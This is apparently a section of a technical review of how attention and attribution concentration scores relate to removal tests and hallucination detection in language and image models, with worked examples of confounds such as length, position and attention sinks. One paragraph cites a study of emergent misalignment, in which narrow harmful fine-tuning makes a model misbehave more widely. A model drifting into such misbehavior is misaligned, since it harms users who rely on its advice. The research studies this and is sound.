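The order also changed on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of everyday objects and materials, some with defects. Rollout was the worst at identifying the pixels the model needed, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.41 to 0.67 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Each Grad-CAM score came from a different, more accurate network, so the gap may reflect the models as well as the methods. Yet rollout's map overlapped the true defects most, scoring 0.24 compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for Grad-CAM.

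### Why the rankings change

Removal tests measure how a model's output changes when its input is altered, so the result depends on how a token is removed. Deleting the token shortens the text and shifts the position of everything after it. Masking it keeps the positions but inserts a symbol that many decoders never saw in training. Replacing its embedding with zeros gives the model a vector that matches no real word. Liu and colleagues therefore averaged over three kinds of removal, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them but hides how much their results differ.

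*ICE* (2026) evaluated seven language models in six languages and found that results for both attention and gradients depended on the removal procedure. The better method also varied with the model and language. For LFM2 in French, gradients scored 73.4% on faithfulness and attention scored 59.6%. For Qwen in German, attention scored slightly higher than gradients, at 82.7% to 80.4%.

Removing a token also changes how the model distributes its attention. Softmax gives the removed token's weight to other tokens, and later layers compute new queries and keys. To separate this effect from the loss of the token's content, Huang and Chan repeated their corrected test with the attention weights frozen at their original values. Input times gradient then did better than attention on sufficiency in both models, but by only about 0.01.

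The results also depend on whether the test protects attention sinks from removal. In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's experiments, this choice determined whether attention weights looked less or more faithful than contribution weights.

The metrics also measure different things. In a text with five interchangeable pieces of evidence, a method that finds only one of them may have good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness. Counting flipped answers also differs from measuring probability, because a confident model's answer can lose a lot of probability before it flips.

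### Order is not concentration

A hard deletion test uses a method's scores only to decide which tokens to delete first, so, like a rank correlation, it can't validate a concentration score. The table shows this for the ten-weight row, after taking the square root or the square of each weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

| Scores | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots | 0.372 | 0.179 | 5.60 |
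| Original weights | 0.708 | 0.507 | 1.97 |
| Squares | 0.887 | 0.935 | 1.07 |

The tokens are deleted in the same order in all three rows, so the rows get the same comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion scores. Even a perfect score would not show whether the prediction depends on one token or on five or six.

Huang and Chan's corrected soft test can't distinguish these rows either, because it raises scores to whatever power keeps the required share of the text, which exactly undoes a square or a square root. The original soft test does distinguish them, but it doesn't separate the effect of a good match in size from the effect of keeping more words.

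Conversely, a method's scores could have the right concentration and still fail every removal test, because the Gini coefficient and HHI stay the same when the same scores are assigned to different tokens.

### A direct check

A more direct test would compare the concentration of a method's scores with the concentration of measured effects. For each token i, a researcher removes that token alone, records the change Δ_i in the answer's log-probability, and converts the changes to shares:

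$$d_i = \frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j|}, \qquad \text{HHI}_{\text{measured}} = \sum_i d_i^2$$

Suppose removing each of four tokens in turn lowers the log-probability by 1.2, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05. The shares are 0.60, 0.30, 0.075 and 0.025, so the HHI is 0.46 and the effective number of tokens is 2.2. A method that scores the tokens 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 ranks them perfectly, so it would pass a deletion test. It would fail a test that compares concentration, because its HHI is 0.81 and its effective number is 1.2.

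The average gap between the two HHIs and their correlation across many prompts both matter, because a method might always overstate concentration and still identify which prompts depend on few tokens. Using prompts of the same length would prevent length alone from producing a correlation. The attention sink needs separate treatment, since the effect of removing it could outweigh every other effect.

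The check is slow but practical for short texts. Value zeroing measures each token's effect by zeroing its representation. Huang and Chan found that it took 45 seconds per film review in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.6 seconds for input times gradient. At that rate, value zeroing would take just over six hours for 500 reviews on one graphics processor.

Measured effects are an imperfect reference because they depend on how tokens are removed and can miss redundant words. If either of two words is enough for an answer and a third adds a little support, removing either of the first two alone has no effect. The third word then gets the whole share, and the HHI is 1. Shapley values correct this by averaging each word's effect over every order in which the words can be added. If the redundant pair is worth 1.0 and the third word 0.1, the first two get 0.5 each and the HHI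 falls to 0.42. Computing Shapley values takes many more runs of the model.

Tokens that matter only in combination are also a problem for concentration indices. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied pairs of closely related blood cell types that share two marker genes. The relevance of those two genes was close to zero when the calculation excluded their interactions with other genes, and often much larger when it included them. Single-token shares can't fully describe such an effect, so for these inputs any index computed from them is a simplification, whichever method produces the shares.

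The removal comparisons in *Noiser*, HETA and Huang and Chan's paper don't report this check. A definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes close, because it requires attribution scores to predict the measured effects of interventions to within a set tolerance. A method that met this standard with a small tolerance for every token would also get the concentration approximately right. Pramanik and colleagues already compare scores with the measured effects of an intervention, but only by rank and only for highly ranked tokens. Extending the intervention to every token in the prompt would provide the measured effects needed to compute a Gini coefficient and HHI.

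## Correlation studies: what concentration scores predict about model output

A concentration score can help predict whether an answer is wrong even if it explains the answer poorly. Most correlation studies of these scores try to detect hallucinations. Several found an association between attention and hallucination, but its direction varies between models, and few compared attention with simpler predictors such as output probability or answer length.

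### Gini coefficients in medical models

MAGIC, the hallucination detector by Acharya and colleagues, uses two Gini coefficients for each attention head, one for the weights from response tokens to the question and one for those to the image. An answer is labeled hallucinated if it scores below 1 on GREEN, an automatic metric for radiology reports. The table gives the AUROC on three sets of questions about medical images.

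| Model | Questions | Best other detector | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Radiology (VQA-RAD) | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Pathology (PathVQA) | 0.870 | 0.857 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Endoscopy (Kvasir-VQA-x1) | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| MedGemma-4B | Radiology | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| MedGemma-4B | Pathology | 0.826 | 0.834 |
| MedGemma-4B | Endoscopy | 0.831 | 0.846 |

MAGIC had the highest AUROC in five of six settings, but its lead was at most 0.015. VQA-RAD has only 451 test questions, so an AUROC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.02, although comparing detectors on the same questions cancels some of that error. The four competing detectors also use attention weights, and none uses output probability or answer length, so the comparison can't show whether the Gini coefficients add any information beyond those two measures.

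In the reported pattern, hallucinated answers have concentrated attention to the text and diffuse attention to the image. In MedGemma-4B, the ten heads with the most significant differences all fit this pattern. In LLaVA-Med-7B, two of the five image heads showed the opposite, and the differences were only 0.003 to 0.016.

The flattened blocks contain no masked entries, because the question and the image both come before the response. But the question block can contain the first token of the text, and the paper doesn't mention removing it. If that token receives 87.5% of the weight on the question and the other question tokens share the rest equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.827 with 20 other tokens and 0.851 with 40. The longer question alone raises it by 0.024, more than any difference listed for LLaVA-Med-7B.

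Answer length can have an even larger effect. If every response token spreads its image attention evenly, a one-token answer has an image coefficient of 0. In a ten-token answer, later tokens also attend to earlier response tokens, so the total weight on the image might fall in equal steps from 0.40 to 0.22. The flattened coefficient is then 0.11, even though each response token still weights all image tokens equally. VQA-RAD and PathVQA mix yes-or-no questions with open-ended ones, so answer length could easily be related to the error rate.

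### Diffuse attention in some models, but not others

For text models, *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha et al., 2026) compared correct and hallucinated answers to general-knowledge questions from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open. GPT-4 labeled the answers, and its labels were correct for 87 to 92% of a manually checked sample. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention was more diffuse when the model hallucinated. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, average entropy hardly changed, but tokens in most heads attended more to themselves during hallucinations.

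The entropy in this study also contains the text length. It treats the whole attention matrix as one distribution, and because each of the n rows sums to 1, it equals

$$H_{\text{joint}} = \ln n + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

where H_i is the entropy of row i. Going from 100 to 200 tokens adds 0.69 even if the average row entropy stays the same. Longer answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake, so length could account for some of the higher entropy in LLaMA and Mistral.

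*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports a similar association in image models, where attention from hallucinated words spreads across the picture and attention from correct words stays on the object. But *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) uses entropy for the opposite reason, suggesting that a model may hallucinate because it focuses too much on particular tokens. A result in either direction could therefore look like confirmation unless researchers state beforehand which one they expect.

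Averaging over heads can also hide a signal. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) found that the weight on the immediately preceding token differed between correct and incorrect answers in a few heads of Llama-3.1 8B, but averaging over all heads largely obscured the difference. A Gini coefficient or an HHI could miss it even within one head, because neither depends on which token receives which weight.

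### Finding the hallucinated words

In *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, Ogasa and Arase (2025) tried to identify the hallucinated words within an answer. They used RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 model responses in which annotators marked every unsupported passage. They gave a small transformer classifier three features per token from every head: the average attention the token gets from later tokens, the entropy of that incoming attention, and the entropy of the token's outgoing attention.

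The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated tokens that the method finds. The fine-tuned models are the same language models, trained to mark hallucinations directly.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Llama-3-8B, average incoming attention only | Llama-3-8B, all three features | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B, all three features |
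|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 59.7 | 54.6 | 56.3 | 58.6 | 50.6 |
| Describing data | 50.4 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 54.9 | 55.2 |
| Summarizing news | 41.6 | 40.5 | 42.7 | 40.4 | 41.5 |

Attention features beat fine-tuning on two of the three tasks, but with Qwen by about one point or less. Most of the performance comes from average incoming attention, which doesn't measure concentration. Adding both entropies raised F1 by one or two points with Llama. The gain on questions may be larger, because the F1 without the entropies is reported as 54.6, but the precision and recall reported with it give 50.4.

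The other baseline, a detector called Lookback Lens, scored at or near zero on two tasks because it labeled almost everything as correct. Flagging every token would have scored 6 to 10, so beating Lookback Lens is weak evidence. The paper has no baseline that uses output probability. The classifier also receives each token's position, and measuring how much of the accuracy comes from where hallucinations tend to occur would require a version that uses position alone.

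The printed formula for incoming entropy divides each weight by the attending token's total instead of the receiving token's total, so the result isn't a true entropy. If ten later tokens each give a token a weight of 0.1, its score is 1.0. If they each give it 0.01, its score is 0.2, although the attention is spread just as evenly. The feature therefore partly duplicates the average incoming attention.

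Ogasa and Arase ran text written by other models through a single model and computed the scores from its attention weights, so the scores don't measure attention in the models that made the errors. The method can therefore be used on closed models, but its success can't show that diffuse or concentrated attention causes hallucinations.

### How token position can reverse a trend

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of a confound, in this case an object word's position in the description. The study measured how much attention each object word in LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions gave to its 20 most attended image patches (top-20 mass), averaged over heads and middle layers. Correct objects scored higher on average than hallucinated ones, as in earlier research, but at most positions hallucinated objects scored at least as high as correct ones.

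Both results can hold because attention to the image falls as a description gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to appear later. An invented example has the same reversal:

| | Early words | Late words | Share of words that are early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Repetition has a similar effect. The first mention of an object draws more attention to the image than later mentions, and descriptions repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions, the difference between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

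A second study of image models, *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026), describes a hallucination in which total attention to the image peaked at the layer that produced the wrong word. Neither study tested the Gini coefficient, but any attention score that changes with position could have the same problem.

### Sinks, output probability and length

*Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, October 2026) compares several ways of summarizing an attention head. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention entropy and four other standard measures had rank correlations between 0.5 and 1 with the weight the head gives its sink. An entropy score that predicts errors may therefore reflect changes in the sink.

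Their alternative treats the attention matrix as an operation on the value vectors and measures how many independent patterns of difference between tokens survive it. Each eigenvalue λ gives the strength of one pattern, and the score is the participation ratio

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The participation ratio is the effective-number formula applied to eigenvalues instead of tokens, then divided by the text length. It distinguishes heads that a row-by-row HHI can't. If every token in a 100-token text attends only to the first token, or if every token attends only to itself, each row has an HHI of 1. The participation ratio is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second.

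Classifiers trained to detect hallucinations in LLaMA-3.1-8B had AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.89 on four sets of questions. These results are for four kinds of spectral features, not for entropy or the Gini coefficient. The new features did best on TruthfulQA (0.845), older features based on the graph Laplacian did best on TriviaQA (0.892) and CoQA (0.852), and the two tied on mathematics problems.

They also built SAUQ, an uncertainty score that needs no training labels, and compared it with measures based on output probability. The table gives prediction rejection ratios, which measure how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when the most uncertain ones are discarded. A ratio of 0 means no improvement over discarding answers at random, and 1 is ideal.

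| Score | LLaMA, questions | LLaMA, summaries | Qwen2.5-7B, questions | Qwen2.5-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Perplexity | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| RAUQ (attention to the preceding token) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| SAUQ | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

SAUQ did best on summaries by LLaMA, but both probability measures beat it on summaries by Qwen. RAUQ and SAUQ also use the probability of each generated token, so neither tests attention alone.

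Viganò and colleagues checked whether length explained SAUQ's advantage over RAUQ on summaries. Comparing only outputs of similar length cut the average advantage from 0.093 to 0.046. The advantage fell from 0.066 to 0.013 on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations, and from 0.121 to 0.078 on XSum, a set of news articles, where it was larger for longer articles. This is good evidence that attention contains some information about errors in long texts, at least for LLaMA, but the information comes from the participation ratio, not an ordinary concentration index.

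### Attention entropy in reinforcement learning

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tests whether attention entropy identifies the tokens from which a model learns best. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They ranked the tokens in each response by entropy and trained on only the lowest or highest 20%.

Training on low-entropy tokens was stable but stopped improving early, while training on high-entropy tokens collapsed in five of eight runs. The other three runs averaged 12.3% on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 5.8% for ordinary training. However, that 12.3% excludes the collapsed runs, and the average over all eight was only 4.6%.

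This study has the most thorough controls. Training on the first 20% of tokens in each response almost completely failed, and training on the last 20% did worse than using all tokens, so position doesn't explain the results. Attention entropy correlated only weakly (−0.19) with the entropy of the next-token probabilities across 97,995 tokens. Choosing tokens by their training loss also led to different behavior.

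The top-k version of entropy uses only the 256 largest weights, renormalized. As with the full entropy, low-entropy tokens needed fewer positions to reach a given share of the weight, but this is almost true by definition, so it adds little support. The results for distance varied more with the entropy measure. Low-entropy tokens attended slightly farther back when entropy was adjusted for length, while high-entropy tokens did with raw entropy. The difference was weaker with the top-k version.

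In a final experiment, the researchers kept all tokens but weighted them by entropy, favoring low-entropy tokens early in training and high-entropy tokens later. The average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.4 to 37.2. Reversing the order gave 36.9, so the order had little effect on the average, although the original schedule did better on AIME.

Because the researchers changed the training, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But it concerns learning rather than whether a finished answer is correct, and all the models came from the Qwen family. The entropy covers every visible position, including the first, so some tokens may have low entropy simply because they gave more weight to that first token, the attention sink.

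### Token attributions and the HHI

Concentration scores on token attributions have similar confounds. *TAME* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave more widely. It computes attribution scores for 409,330 response tokens from medical-advice training data and finds that the scores have a Gini coefficient of 0.71 for a Llama model and 0.73 for a Qwen model. The highest scores fell on words such as "completely" and "safe", which make the advice sound more certain than it should. But the scores also had a rank correlation of 0.68 with how improbable each token was under the original model, so some tokens could score highly just because they were improbable.

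Published work mostly uses entropy and the Gini coefficient, and none of these prediction studies uses the HHI by name. The closest equivalent is the HHI-based concentration measure that Xue and colleagues use to compare model designs. Studies often use the Gini coefficient descriptively too. In *LoopVL*, which runs the same layers twice, the average coefficient for image attention rises from 0.41 to 0.86 at the start of the second pass. The paper warns that a high value doesn't identify attention sinks or the tokens that cause an answer.

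### How to separate a signal from a confound

Answer length alone can produce a respectable AUROC. Suppose wrong answers average 40 tokens and correct ones 30, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. A detector that only counts tokens would have an AUROC of 0.68, close to MAGIC's 0.69 for MedGemma-4B on radiology questions. A fair test would compare answers with matched prompt and response lengths, or first train a classifier on length, position and output probability and then measure how much adding a concentration score improves it.

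Zohrabi and colleagues offer a way to do this for position and repetition. They train one classifier on data in which correct and hallucinated objects are equally common at every position and repetition count, so those features no longer help. A second classifier uses only position and repetition. If f and g are their estimates of the probability that an object is correct, the combined estimate is

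$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If f = 0.6 and g = 0.9, the combined probability is 0.93. If f = 0.5, the combined probability equals g, so attention adds nothing. If the first classifier's output stayed near 0.5 on new data, that would show that an apparent attention signal came from position and repetition.

To test whether attention sinks explain a correlation, researchers can use the first token's share of attention and the concentration among the remaining tokens as separate predictors. If the second predictor is no longer accurate, the original correlation came from the sink.

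Testing on held-out models is harder because a head in one model has no exact counterpart in another, so a classifier with a learned weight for each head can't transfer directly. Researchers can instead use one group of models to choose the index, the layers and the expected direction of the effect, then apply those choices unchanged to another group. Jalilifard and colleagues found higher entropy for hallucinations in LLaMA and Mistral, but a prediction based on that pattern would fail this test on Phi-4.
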